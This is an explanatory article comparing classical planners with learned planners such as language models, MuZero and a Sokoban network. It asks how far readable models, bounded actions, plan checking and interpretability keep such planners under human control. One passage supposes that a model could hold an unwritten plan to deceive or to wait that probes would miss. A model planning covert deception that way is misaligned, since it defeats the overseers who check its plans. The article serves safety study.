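# How Learned AI Planners Differ from Classical Planning Tools

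## Classical planners, learned planners and the four conditions

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how computers can find the steps that lead from a given situation to a goal. For about fifty years, the typical planning program was a classical planner, which searches for a sequence of actions using a model of the world that people have written. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now produce plans too, as do systems that learn to act by trial and error. Both are learned planners, meaning that their ability to plan comes from training.

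Classical planners were fairly easy to control because they met four conditions, though these had little to do with anyone's concern for safety. People could read the model, the planner could use only the actions on a fixed list, a machine could check the result, and the program captured far less about the task than its users understood. Learned planners meet only some of these conditions, or none.

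### The classical planning task

The usual formalism goes back to STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described it in *STRIPS* before they had finished programming it. They wanted it for a robot, later known as Shakey, that rolled between rooms and pushed boxes.

Nguyen (2026), in *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan*, gives a compact modern definition. A task has four parts: a finite set *F* of facts, a start state *I*, a set *A* of actions and a goal *G*. A state is simply the set of facts that are true at one moment, and any fact outside the set is false. Each action *a* carries three lists of facts: its preconditions pre(*a*), the facts it adds, add(*a*), and the facts it deletes, del(*a*). Applying an action in a state *s* takes three operations, in this order:

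1. Check that every precondition is in *s*. If one is missing, the action cannot happen.
2. Remove the deleted facts.
3. Add the new ones.

In symbols, if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, the next state is (*s* ∖ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). A solution is a sequence of actions that starts from *I*, satisfies the preconditions at every step, and ends in a state containing all of *G*.

The rule leaves out facts that an action doesn't change, and these are assumed to stay as they were. Cordell Green's earlier planner, built on a general theorem prover, needed separate axioms to establish, for instance, that objects keep their positions when the robot moves. Fikes and Nilsson listed only the changes instead. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) called this the "STRIPS assumption" and considered the representation built on it arguably their main technical contribution. They also acknowledged that the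 assumption allowed only one action at a time, with effects that were in practice instantaneous, and that nothing in the world could change unless the plan changed it.

### A delivery in three steps

Suppose a truck and a package are both in Paris, and the package needs to go to London. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) introduces planning with a similar example. Seven possible facts describe the situation: the truck is in Paris, the truck is in London, the package is in Paris, the package is in London, the package is on the truck, a route runs from Paris to London, and a route runs from London to Paris. Four of these are true at the start, since the truck and the package are in Paris and both routes exist. The goal is a single fact, that the package is in London.

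| Step | Preconditions | Deleted | Added | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | Truck in Paris, package in Paris |
| Load the package in Paris | Truck in Paris, package in Paris | Package in Paris | Package on truck | Truck in Paris, package on truck |
| Drive from Paris to London | Truck in Paris, route from Paris to London | Truck in Paris | Truck in London | Truck in London, package on truck |
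| Unload the package in London | Truck in London, package on truck | Package on truck | Package in London | Truck in London, package in London |

The two route facts belong to every state, since no action deletes them, and the last column leaves them out to save space.

If the truck drives first, the plan fails at its second step, because loading in London requires the package to be in London and the state does not include that fact. A planner finds such failures by searching. Seven facts allow 128 combinations, but only six can occur (two places for the truck times three for the package), so a program can try everything here almost instantly. It cannot do that for serious tasks like those in the benchmark that Corrêa and colleagues built, which includes block-stacking problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than a thousand steps. STRIPS narrowed its search by identifying the differences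 between the current state and the goal, then looking for actions whose added facts would remove them.

The goal mentions the package but not the truck, so a plan that leaves the truck in London still fully achieves it. A user who wanted the truck back in Paris would have had to include that in the goal.

Researchers write tasks like this in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which a committee drew up for a planning competition in 1998. A domain file defines the kinds of object, the possible relations between them and the available actions; this is the domain model. A separate task file lists the particular objects, the start state and the goal. The actions in the domain file are action schemas, templates with blanks for the objects. Driving looks like this:

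```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (route ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

Filling the schema's blanks with a particular truck and two cities gives the second step of the plan above. PDDL has no delete list, so the "not" in the last line marks the fact that the action deletes. The language's manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), limits the notation to what its designers called the "physics" of a domain, meaning what can be true and what actions do. They left out all "advice" about which action suits which goal, and left each planner's builders to add their own.

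### How people used the plans

The formalism does not specify who acts on a plan. The robot Shakey carried out the plans STRIPS produced, with no person between the planner and the robot. After each step, a monitoring program tested whether the facts that the rest of the plan needed were still true. If they were not, the program retried an earlier part of the plan or called for a new one.

Several later systems involved the user in planning. O-Plan, from the University of Edinburgh, filled in a table of alternative plans, with one column for each option and one row for each criterion. *Generation of Multiple Qualitatively Different Plan Options*, by Tate, Dalton and Levine, describes a demonstration in which a user must get help to injured people in three cities on an imaginary island. The user has O-Plan make one plan for clear weather and another for a storm. After news of an explosion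 at a power station, the user splits the storm option in two and adds repair and bomb disposal to one branch. PASSAT, from SRI, gave users a larger role. They built and altered plans themselves, drawing on a library of templates as much as they wanted. *Mixed-initiative Planning in PASSAT*, by Myers, Jarvis and colleagues, presents the system's tools as an aid to human planning skill and explicitly not a replacement for it.

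The most telling case is MAPGEN, which NASA used for the two rovers that landed on Mars in January 2004. Unlike a STRIPS planner, it represented activities as intervals of time linked by constraints. A member of staff used it to build each rover's plan for the next day, then had to defend the plan to scientists and mission specialists at an approval meeting. MAPGEN also had a command that planned everything at once. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, reports that the command worked well, fitting in nearly as many observations as possible, but that staff rarely used it because they could not explain the structure of such a plan at the meeting and because the plans fell short on preferences that nobody had managed to encode. Instead, they had the program insert a few requests at a time, which let them understand the plan as it grew.

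### Three kinds of learned planner

A language model begins as a network trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further, in part by rewarding correct answers. It can write a whole plan from a description of a task, even though nobody programs a planning algorithm into it. Corrêa and colleagues gave several models the PDDL files for 360 newly generated tasks, along with two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's strongest model at the time of the experiment, solved 245. The best classical planner tested solved 234 with half an hour for each task, and GPT-3.5, a much older language model, solved none. The language models used far more computing power. They also lack the guarantees a classical planner can offer, that its plans are valid and that it will find a plan if one exists,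 so the researchers checked every plan with a separate validation program.

An agent that plans while it acts works differently from an offline planner, even if both use the same language model. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference precisely. An offline planner receives a description of the task and returns either a complete plan or the verdict that no plan exists. It may reason internally for as long as it likes first, but it gets nothing further from the environment. An online agent chooses one call at a time, based on all its earlier calls and their results. Some calls only inspect the world and others change it. In the delivery example, such an agent might look up where the truck is, load the package, look again, and only then decide to drive, without ever having formed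 a three-step plan.

Every model that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested succeeded less often online than offline. In principle, an agent with a large enough budget of calls should do at least as well online, because it can read the task, plan the whole thing and then carry out the plan. In the tests, the agents changed the world far more often than they inspected it, and most of their failed runs ended in an action whose preconditions did not hold. At least one of the models was already dated, so the result is a poor guide to what current agents can do, but it shows that skill at writing plans does not necessarily carry over to acting.

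Reinforcement learning produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action from the current situation. The system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. For the delivery, a policy is a short table with an action for each of the six possible states. For example, if the truck and the package are both in Paris, the action is to load the package; if the package is on the truck in Paris, it is to drive to London; and if the truck is in London without the package, it is to drive back for it. Following the table from the start produces the same three steps as the plan, but the table doesn't contain the plan. In a realistic system, the table is a trained network with far too many numbers for anyone to read.

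Some reinforcement-learning systems search ahead. To do so, they need a world model that predicts the results of actions. People can supply this model, for example as the rules of a board game, or the system can learn it. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2019, mastered chess and Go by searching in a learned model whose internal states need not correspond to anything a player could name. A system without a world model acts without searching ahead. Whether this counts as planning is partly a matter of definition, but the system's behaviour can be as far-sighted as a planner's, and behaviour is what matters for safety.

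### The four conditions

The restrictions that came with classical planners can now be put more exactly.

1. A readable model. People have written down every fact and every action that the planner takes into account, in a notation they can read and correct. When a plan rested on a mistake about the world, a user could find the line responsible and change it.
2. Bounded actions. Each step of a plan fills in an action schema from a list that was complete before planning began. A user knew in advance every kind of step that a plan could contain, whatever the goal.
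3. Checkable plans. The plan exists in full before anyone carries it out, and a separate program can run it through the domain model to confirm that each step is allowed and that it reaches the goal. A user did not have to trust the planner, since the check would expose an error in its search.
4. A planner far less capable than its user. Beyond what the model contains, the planner has no knowledge or skill that bears on the task, while the user has a great deal. A user could recognise a plan that passed every formal test and was still a bad idea.

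Classical planners were better than people at some things, which complicates the capability condition. They searched far faster, and the staff of the Mars mission already had trouble following MAPGEN's output when it planned a whole day by itself. Users were protected because the programs were narrow. A delivery planner had no facts about dispatchers, so it could not exploit the habits of the dispatcher who read its output. In a 2012 debate over "tool AI", software that would only advise, participants disagreed about how far a user can judge plans from a system that is not narrow in this way.

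A system can meet some of the four conditions without meeting others. When Corrêa and colleagues had a language model write plans from PDDL files, the validation program still checked each plan from start to finish and allowed only the listed actions. The readable-model condition was only partly met, because the PDDL model still determined which plans were valid but was not all that the planner used. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the files with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner, GPT-5 went from 205 solved tasks to 152 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 245 to 231. The online agents of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also had a fixed list of actions, and a hidden PDDL model tested each action when it was used, but there was no complete plan to check beforehand. A game-playing policy may have neither a readable model nor a plan and still be limited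 to legal moves and unable to do anything outside the game.

Human approval is not one of the four conditions. A manager can approve or reject a chatbot's plan for reorganising a department, just as the Mars scientists could approve or reject a day's activities, even if the chatbot's plan meets none of the conditions. The conditions affect how much the approval is worth.

Some proposals aim to recover part of this protection by dividing the work. In the open agency Eric Drexler describes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, competing models generate plans, people choose among the plans with advice from AI systems, and specialised systems carry out bounded tasks. Safeguarded AI, a more formal design, adds a gatekeeper that lets an AI system act only within a verified specification.

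## The model of the world a plan rests on

### What a reader can learn from a domain model

The four-line drive schema in the delivery example shows much of what its author assumed. Driving has no preconditions beyond the truck's position and a route, so trucks never run out of fuel. Driving also always succeeds, so a truck that leaves Paris for London is in London at the next step. The loading action has no capacity limit, so one truck could carry any number of packages. Someone who knows haulage could read the file, question any of these assumptions and correct the ones that matter, for instance by adding a fuel fact to the preconditions of driving.

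But those objections come from the reader's knowledge of trucks. The word "fuel" appears nowhere in the file, and only a reader who is already thinking of fuel will notice. Suppose customs officers sometimes hold packages at the border. If neither the author nor the reader thinks of customs, the file looks complete to both of them, and the planner returns a valid plan for a package that never arrives. The notation makes such gaps easy to miss, because leaving customs out has the same effect as stating that there are none. (The program around the model can be wrong too, as NASA found in 1999 when a timing error halted its Remote Agent software during a test aboard a spacecraft.)

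Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a model captures the properties that matter for some purpose and need not reproduce every detail. People choose what to leave out of a classical planner's domain model, and those omissions also limit the range of problems the planner can handle. When a system learns its world model, training determines what is left out.

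### MuZero's value-equivalent model

MuZero is the clearest example, because it has a separate world model and searches in it. It consists of three networks:

- A representation network turns the current observation, such as a board position, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
- A dynamics network takes a hidden state and an action, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
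- A prediction network takes a hidden state and returns a policy, here a probability for each possible move, and a value, which is the total future reward to expect.

To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible continuations by repeatedly applying the dynamics network. The policy steers the search towards promising branches, and the value estimates the outcome from the end of each branch onwards. The system then favours the move that the search visited most.

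*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes how training shapes these networks. The training program takes a stretch of a recorded game and runs the dynamics network along the moves played, for five or ten steps. At each step it compares the predicted reward, policy and value with their targets. The reward target is the reward the game gave, the policy target is the share of visits the search gave to each move, and the value target is the sum of the rewards over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the rewards after that. The program adds up the errors and adjusts all the networks together to reduce the total, which includes no term comparing the hidden state with the real next position.

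A model is value-equivalent if it predicts the same rewards and values as the real environment, even if it gets other things wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that such a model can be good for making decisions despite reconstructing images poorly, and that a model that produces convincing images can be useless for control if it misses what earns the reward.

In the delivery example, suppose the only reward comes when the package reaches London. The package is there in two of the six possible states, one with the truck in London and one with the truck back in Paris. Neither state leads to any further reward, so a value-equivalent model may represent both with the same numbers. The PDDL goal also left out the truck's location, but every PDDL state still recorded it, which a value-equivalent model may not do. A value-equivalent model can omit anything that doesn't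 affect the reward, including side effects the designers forgot to penalise.

Jinke He and colleagues tested how accurately MuZero's model predicts reward. They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward that sequences of actions earned in the real environment with the total the model predicted. The errors were close to zero over one or two steps. They grew steadily with the length of the sequence, even for the agent's usual behaviour, and were larger for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose.

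This second pattern affected the search. Normally the policy confines the search to moves the agent already favours. When He and colleagues removed that guidance, planning in the learned model worked to some extent for the cart but failed completely for the spacecraft and for Breakout. The same search in a perfect model did far better. They concluded that the policy also keeps the search in the region where the model is accurate, although nobody had designed it to do so.

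A domain model applies the same rules to every sequence of actions, whoever proposes it, which is why a separate program can use it to check a plan. MuZero's model would be unreliable for checking a plan unlike the ones MuZero makes, such as a cautious alternative a person might suggest.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) made these errors visible in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* by training MuZero on five games together with a decoder, an extra network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the board or screen. For small-board Go and for Gomoku, a game of getting five stones in a row, the pictures stayed accurate for several steps ahead but were blurred by step twenty. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball and the ghosts were lost first. Pictures of unfamiliar positions were worse throughout. In one Gomoku search tree, the decoder showed branches in which a stone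 was placed on an occupied point, and others in which White completed a row after Black had already won.

MuZero still played well. Guei and colleagues found that overestimates and underestimates of value partly cancelled out when the search averaged over many positions, and that values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of a game. More search improved play in Go and Gomoku, but play in Breakout and Ms. Pacman got worse once the search ran to thousands of simulations. The decoder makes the hidden states easier to interpret, but training it alongside the other networks pushes them to keep the information needed to produce an image. An ordinary MuZero is trained without a decoder, so its hidden states may hold less of that information.

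### Reading a plan inside a Sokoban network

Many reinforcement-learning systems are "model-free", meaning their designers gave them no separate world model and no search procedure. Some behave as if they planned anyway. Researchers have closely studied one such network, which Guez and colleagues published in 2019 and trained on the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, and a good player has to look ahead. The network plays better when it has extra time before its first move.

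Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while it plays. They first guessed that a plan might record, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it, or "never" for either. To test this, they used linear probes, very simple classifiers trained to predict these labels from the activations. A probe for one square had only 160 adjustable numbers, too few to solve the puzzle. The probes did far better than similar classifiers given the board directly, so the network itself had to be computing most of the information they used to predict the labels.

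When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time, and some changed course after running into an obstacle. The predictions became more accurate if the player had to stand still for five steps.

A probe can succeed on information that a network never uses, so the researchers also altered the network's activations to see whether its behaviour changed. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then added numbers taken from the probes to the activations to mark the short route as "never" and point the first square towards the long one. Depending on which of the network's three layers they altered, the player took the long route in 90 to 99% of levels and pushed a box along the long route in 56 to 81%. With random numbers of similar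 size, the rates were about 30% for the player and 4 to 32% for the box.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests on harder puzzles. The probe for box movements predicted moves up to about 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. Changing what the probe read at a square changed the box's direction as intended about half the time. Many of the failures were pushes that would have ruined the puzzle. The success rate rose to 82.5% if success meant getting the box to go in any one of the three other directions. The probe for the player's movements also predicted well, but changing its reading changed the player's next move as intended in only 7% of cases.

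They had little evidence, however, that the network compares several complete plans and picks the best, as a textbook search would. They looked for a stored score for each plan and did not find one. Instead, the network seemed to improve its plan by revising it, and the player sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level while the network did this.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained much of the mechanism from the network's weights, the fixed numbers that training leaves behind. The network stores its working state in 96 channels, each a grid the size of the board. In 59 of them, which they called path channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. This gave them the plan without any probe. The algorithm that builds it runs roughly as follows:

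1. The network marks a few squares next to boxes and targets with likely directions.
2. Small patterns of weights extend each mark by a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They prefer straight lines to turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights pass these back along the path and erase its last few steps, which leaves room for another route.
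4. Where two directions compete for one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

The last step helps settle the earlier doubt about search. Alternatives briefly exist side by side, but they compete square by square, and no separate stage scores each one as a whole. The weights in the second step also amount to part of a domain model, since they encode which square a box reaches when it moves in a given direction. When the researchers wiped the memory of the path channels, the share of puzzles solved fell by 58%. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10%, and nobody could find a meaning for 21 of those.

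This is the most complete account anyone has given of a plan inside a learned system, and the conditions were unusually favorable. The network has 1.29 million weights, against 14 billion in a medium-sized language model. It plays Sokoban, a game in which the whole board is visible, only four moves are possible, and nothing happens by chance. Each part of the network's working state corresponds to a square of the board, so researchers knew where to look, and the game is simple enough that they could guess what to look for. Even so, it took until six years after the network was introduced to produce this partial explanation.

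### What an agent's competence implies about its model

An outsider may be able to recover a world model without examining the network's internals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent which reliably achieves a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must have learned how its environment works, and that an outsider can extract this knowledge by watching which actions the agent chooses.

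The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probabilities of moving between states never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the state fully and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A goal is a sequence of stages to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of stages in the longest sequence. The agent has failure rate δ for goals up to depth *n* if, for every goal of depth *n* or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

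The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the crossing from Paris to London is sometimes cancelled, and someone wants to find the cancellation rate implied by the agent's behaviour. They give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can sound the horn first and then meet at most *k* cancellations in fifty attempts, or flash the lights first and then meet more than *k*. A competent agent chooses the likelier option, so its first action shows which one that is. Repeating the test for each *k* shows where the choice flips. If it flips at about five, the agent is acting as though one crossing in ten is cancelled.

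Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and let *P̂* be the estimate that this procedure extracts. Then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals and as it fails less often. For an agent that manages goals of depth 51 with a failure rate of 0.2, the denominator is 50 × 0.8 = 40, and the bound works out like this:

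| True probability *P* | Largest possible error | Error divided by *P* | Depth at which the bound falls to *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.67 | 24 |
| 0.01 | 0.022 | 2.2 | 249 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 7.1 | 2,499 |

The extracted probability is a decent estimate for an outcome with an even chance of happening. But if the outcome happens one time in a hundred, the possible error is more than twice the probability itself, so the theorem allows for an agent that treats the outcome as impossible. The depth needed to rule this out is roughly inversely proportional to the outcome's probability. Richens and colleagues also conclude that imperfect agents need not learn some of the rarer transitions.

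A bound of this kind limits what we can infer about an agent's world model from its competence. It does not show that any particular agent ignores rare events, and some agents may represent them well. But training gives agents little incentive to do so. If a task carries a one-in-a-hundred risk once, ignoring that risk causes failure in about one run in a hundred, which is small compared with a failure rate of 0.2. Someone writing a domain model can include a bridge collapse because it would be terrible, however rarely it happens. Training gives the collapse weight only through its effect on reward, so a learned agent may not model a rare disaster unless its designers penalize that disaster heavily or show it to the agent often.

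Richens and colleagues think their result could be useful for safety. People often cannot write an accurate model of a complex environment, but under the theorem they can extract one from the agent, and this model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. The researchers tested a simplified version of the extraction procedure on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The procedure worked well on average, even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

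Two of the assumptions restrict this use more than the experiment's small size does. First, the investigator has to start with a list of the states. Making that list is much of the work of writing a domain model, and it can get long. An empty Sokoban board with four boxes allows about 38 million positions. Second, every state must be reachable from every other, which rules out anything irreversible. That excludes Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner stays there, and most serious accidents.

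The theorem shows that the environment's probabilities can be reconstructed from the agent's policy, but it leaves open whether the agent uses them to plan. It also does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues proved separately that such an agent can behave perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

Two papers extended the result in 2026. In one, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) proved a version for agents that choose partly at random and cannot see the whole state, provided the failure rate is below one half. The goals in this version still refer to the true states, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need to know the underlying world at all.

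Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals, with just two alternatives, are enough for an agent that doesn't act at random, and that the error then shrinks faster as goals get deeper. This procedure also estimates the probabilities of rare outcomes poorly. It begins by asking the agent to choose between getting an outcome on the next attempt and avoiding it on all *n* attempts. If the agent chooses to avoid it, the procedure records the probability as zero. With fifty attempts, even a perfect agent makes that choice for any outcome less likely than about 5.6%.

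Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, questioned the premise that an agent is competent at everything. They proved that an imperfect agent of a standard kind, one whose choice depends only on the current state and the goal, cannot keep to any fixed failure rate below 1 once goals may be arbitrarily deep. They therefore certify an agent's model one transition at a time, using goals that depend on that transition alone. For δ below one half, their bound on the error is

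(1 / (2(*n* + 1)) + δ*P*(1 − *P*)) / (1 − 2δ)

With *n* = 51 and δ = 0.2, this gives 0.10 when the true probability is 0.5 and 0.019 when it is 0.01, which is nearly twice the probability itself. The method suits a task that depends on a few known steps, such as logging in to a website or submitting an order. It can't reveal a danger that nobody has identified, because the certification algorithm needs the true probability as an input to check the agent against.

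### Unwritten planning in language models

A language model can write out its plan, although the written reasoning may not match the computation behind it. It may also plan without writing the plan down. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) proposes a strict test for this unwritten planning. The model must have an internal representation of a future word that causes it to produce that word later (forward planning) and shapes the words in between so that the future word fits (backward planning).

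The simplest task was to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", and a model can choose "an" over the more common "a" only if it already represents the noun internally. The models tested were from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, always chose "a". The 14-billion-weight model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

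Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express part of a model's activity as many features. Only a few features are active at once, and people can label most of them. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for "accountant" was active before the model produced the article, and it fed into features that promote "an". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. In cases a model had got wrong, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, while boosting random features did not.

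Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead, and the evidence for such planning was weaker. After the first line of a couplet, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for its rhyme and boosted those for another. The larger models then ended the second line on the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% accuracy without the intervention. But the rest of the line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original line had. The models mostly wrote the line and retrieved the rhyme from the earlier text near the end. They sometimes prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night", and larger models did this more often.

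Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied couplets in three families of models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, before the second line began. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts in Google's Gemma-3-27B. It did almost nothing in every other model, because those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line and did not use the rhyme information at the line break. An auditor using only a probe would have missed this difference and reported the same plan in all three families.

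These are small models by current standards, and the tasks are close to grammar exercises. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues had already found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more capable model, chose a rhyme in advance and built the line towards it. Unwritten planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 family, so the results are best read as a minimum for larger models. Larger models are harder to study because, as Hanna and Ameisen note, few open models above 8 billion weights have transcoders. A plan to deceive or to wait would also be much harder to label than a planned word like "accountant".

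### How far interpretability restores a readable model

Interpretability methods can now recover specific content from a learned planner, including most of a plan and some of the rules behind it in Sokoban. With a classical planner, the user also knew that the domain model contained everything the planner could take into account. If "customs" did not appear there, the planner could not consider customs. When researchers fail to find a concept in a network, they may have used the wrong probe, or the concept may be in channels that nobody has labelled. These methods can therefore already be useful for finding a particular known danger, but they can't yet support a claim that a danger is absent.

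Corrections to a learned planner are also less likely to last. In a classical planner, adding a fuel requirement to the drive schema changes every later plan that involves driving. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced a worse plan on the Sokoban network in 2024 and then stopped intervening, the network usually found and followed a better one, because they had changed only that plan and not the process that makes plans. The 2025 study came closer to a lasting edit. The researchers strengthened the weights that extend paths by a factor of 1.4, which let a network trained on small boards solve a puzzle forty squares wide. They could do this because they understood what those weights did, and nobody understands a whole language model that well.

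The gap matters most for things that nobody has thought of. Probes need labels that someone has chosen, and the theorem needs a list of states, so a researcher who never thinks of customs will not look for it in a network. The reader of the PDDL file did not notice that it was missing, but the classical planner could not use customs officers in a plan because the file left them out. A language model was trained on text about them, so it could use them in a plan without the researcher knowing.

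## The actions a plan may contain

Even if a planner's model includes customs officers, its plans can affect them only through the actions available to it. The delivery planner has three action schemas, for driving, loading and unloading, so its plans cannot include bribing or misleading anyone.

### What a list of schemas guarantees

Suppose the delivery company has 3 trucks, 10 cities and 20 packages. The planner fills in the blanks of each schema with these objects:

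- Driving takes a truck, a city to leave and a city to reach, which gives 3 × 10 × 10 = 300 actions.
- Loading takes a package, a truck and a city, which gives 20 × 3 × 10 = 600.
- Unloading takes the same kinds of object and gives another 600.

That makes at most 1,500 actions, and the planner can propose nothing else. (The true number is lower, since 30 of the drives would take a truck to the city it is already in.) A language model's action can be a message. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the words and word fragments the model writes with, there would be 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible messages of 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but if only ten tokens made sense at each point, 10¹⁰⁰ messages would remain.

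Delivery plans, too, are far too numerous to read, since 1,500 choices at each of 100 steps give more than 10³¹⁷ sequences. But a user can work out some things that no plan can do by reading the three schemas, before planning starts and without knowing the goal. This is possible because, within the model, each step does only what its schema lists. A fact that is false at the start stays false if no schema adds it, and a fact that is true at the start stays true if no schema deletes it. None of the three schemas adds or deletes a route, so no plan of any length can open or close a road. Loading and unloading each delete one location for a package and add another, so no plan can lose or duplicate a package. A user can't rule out outcomes this way by reading a language model's vocabulary, because a token has no preconditions or effects of its own.

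### Harm from permitted actions

A plan can be harmful even if each of its steps is permitted. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect as any change that carrying out a plan causes but the goal does not explicitly specify.

In one example, a robot truck crosses a grid to reach a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain, but neither can enter an oily square. The truck's goal is only to reach the factory, so the direct route is a valid plan made entirely of permitted moves, even though it cuts the animals off from all three places. The truck can also clean up to three squares. If it cleans the right ones, the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain by a different path.

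An ordinary planner has no reason to clean anything. Klassen and colleagues supplied one by rewriting the planning problem so that side effects cost something, then giving it to a standard planner that looks for the cheapest plan. One version charges for every fact that has changed without the goal requiring it. Another charges for every goal that some other agent could reach before and can't reach now, and it works roughly as follows:

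1. The truck reaches the factory, and a bookkeeping action copies the state at that moment.
2. The planner takes the part of one animal and either finds it a path to its goal or pays a penalty.
3. The planner restores the copied state and does the same for the next goal.

The optimal solution begins with the truck plan that makes the fewest goals unreachable, or the least important ones if the user has weighted them differently.

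On the wildlife problem, the ordinary plan had 17 side effects. Penalizing changed facts reduced this to 13 but still left all three animal goals unreachable, because an oily square in an empty corner carried the same penalty as one in front of the fountain. Penalizing lost goals reduced the number of unreachable animal goals from three to one. Planning time rose from half a second to 38 seconds.

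The method requires someone to list the other agents' possible goals, and it assumes that those agents wait until the truck has finished. The domain model must also include a fact for oil.

In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and Muise argue that unwanted side effects may become more likely when systems learn their domain models from data. When people wrote the model and the goal together, the goal usually dealt with whatever the model contained. Someone who sets a goal for a learned model may not know which facts are in it. But a large learned model might also include a fact about oil that no human author would have thought to write, and a planner could then try to protect it. A user who already has a particular danger in mind, such as oil beside the fountain, has a simpler remedy. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann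 and colleagues, 2022) develops ways for a planner to handle a condition that must stay false throughout the plan.

### Bounded moves without a readable model

Reinforcement-learning agents often have a short, fixed list of actions. The Sokoban networks had four moves, and a program playing Go on a full-sized board has 362, one for each point and one for passing. Training can change which moves the system chooses but cannot add new ones. The system has no schemas to read, but this matters less in a game, because the rules still determine the effect of every move. Anyone who knows the rules of Sokoban, for example, knows that no policy can pull a box.

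Designers may limit a robot arm's motors to a set range of forces, but that doesn't determine what the arm's actions will do. The same push can close a drawer or trap someone's hand, depending on what is in front of the arm.

### From a step in words to a click

Suppose the delivery company asks a language-model agent to get a package to London and tell the recipient when it will arrive. The agent's plan might contain the step "let the recipient know", with no stated preconditions or effects. The step could mean an email, a phone call or a public post, and whoever carries it out decides which.

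An agent that uses tools acts by calling named functions supplied by its developers. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function for sending email, with blanks for the recipient, subject and body, as an action with a clear meaning. This function closely resembles an action schema, but the blanks in the drive schema take only one of 3 trucks and two of 10 cities, while the body of an email can be any text. The agent can use the same function to send a delivery time or a threat. All 10⁵⁰⁰ messages are available again, and their effects depend on who reads them.

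Code allows an even wider range of actions, because "run this program" is a single permitted action that covers anything the computer will allow. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) note in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* that no rule about permitted characters could allow a command that installs a program while blocking one that deletes a bank statement. Their system breaks each command into parts, checks each one, and refuses anything it cannot analyse, including loops and unknown programs.

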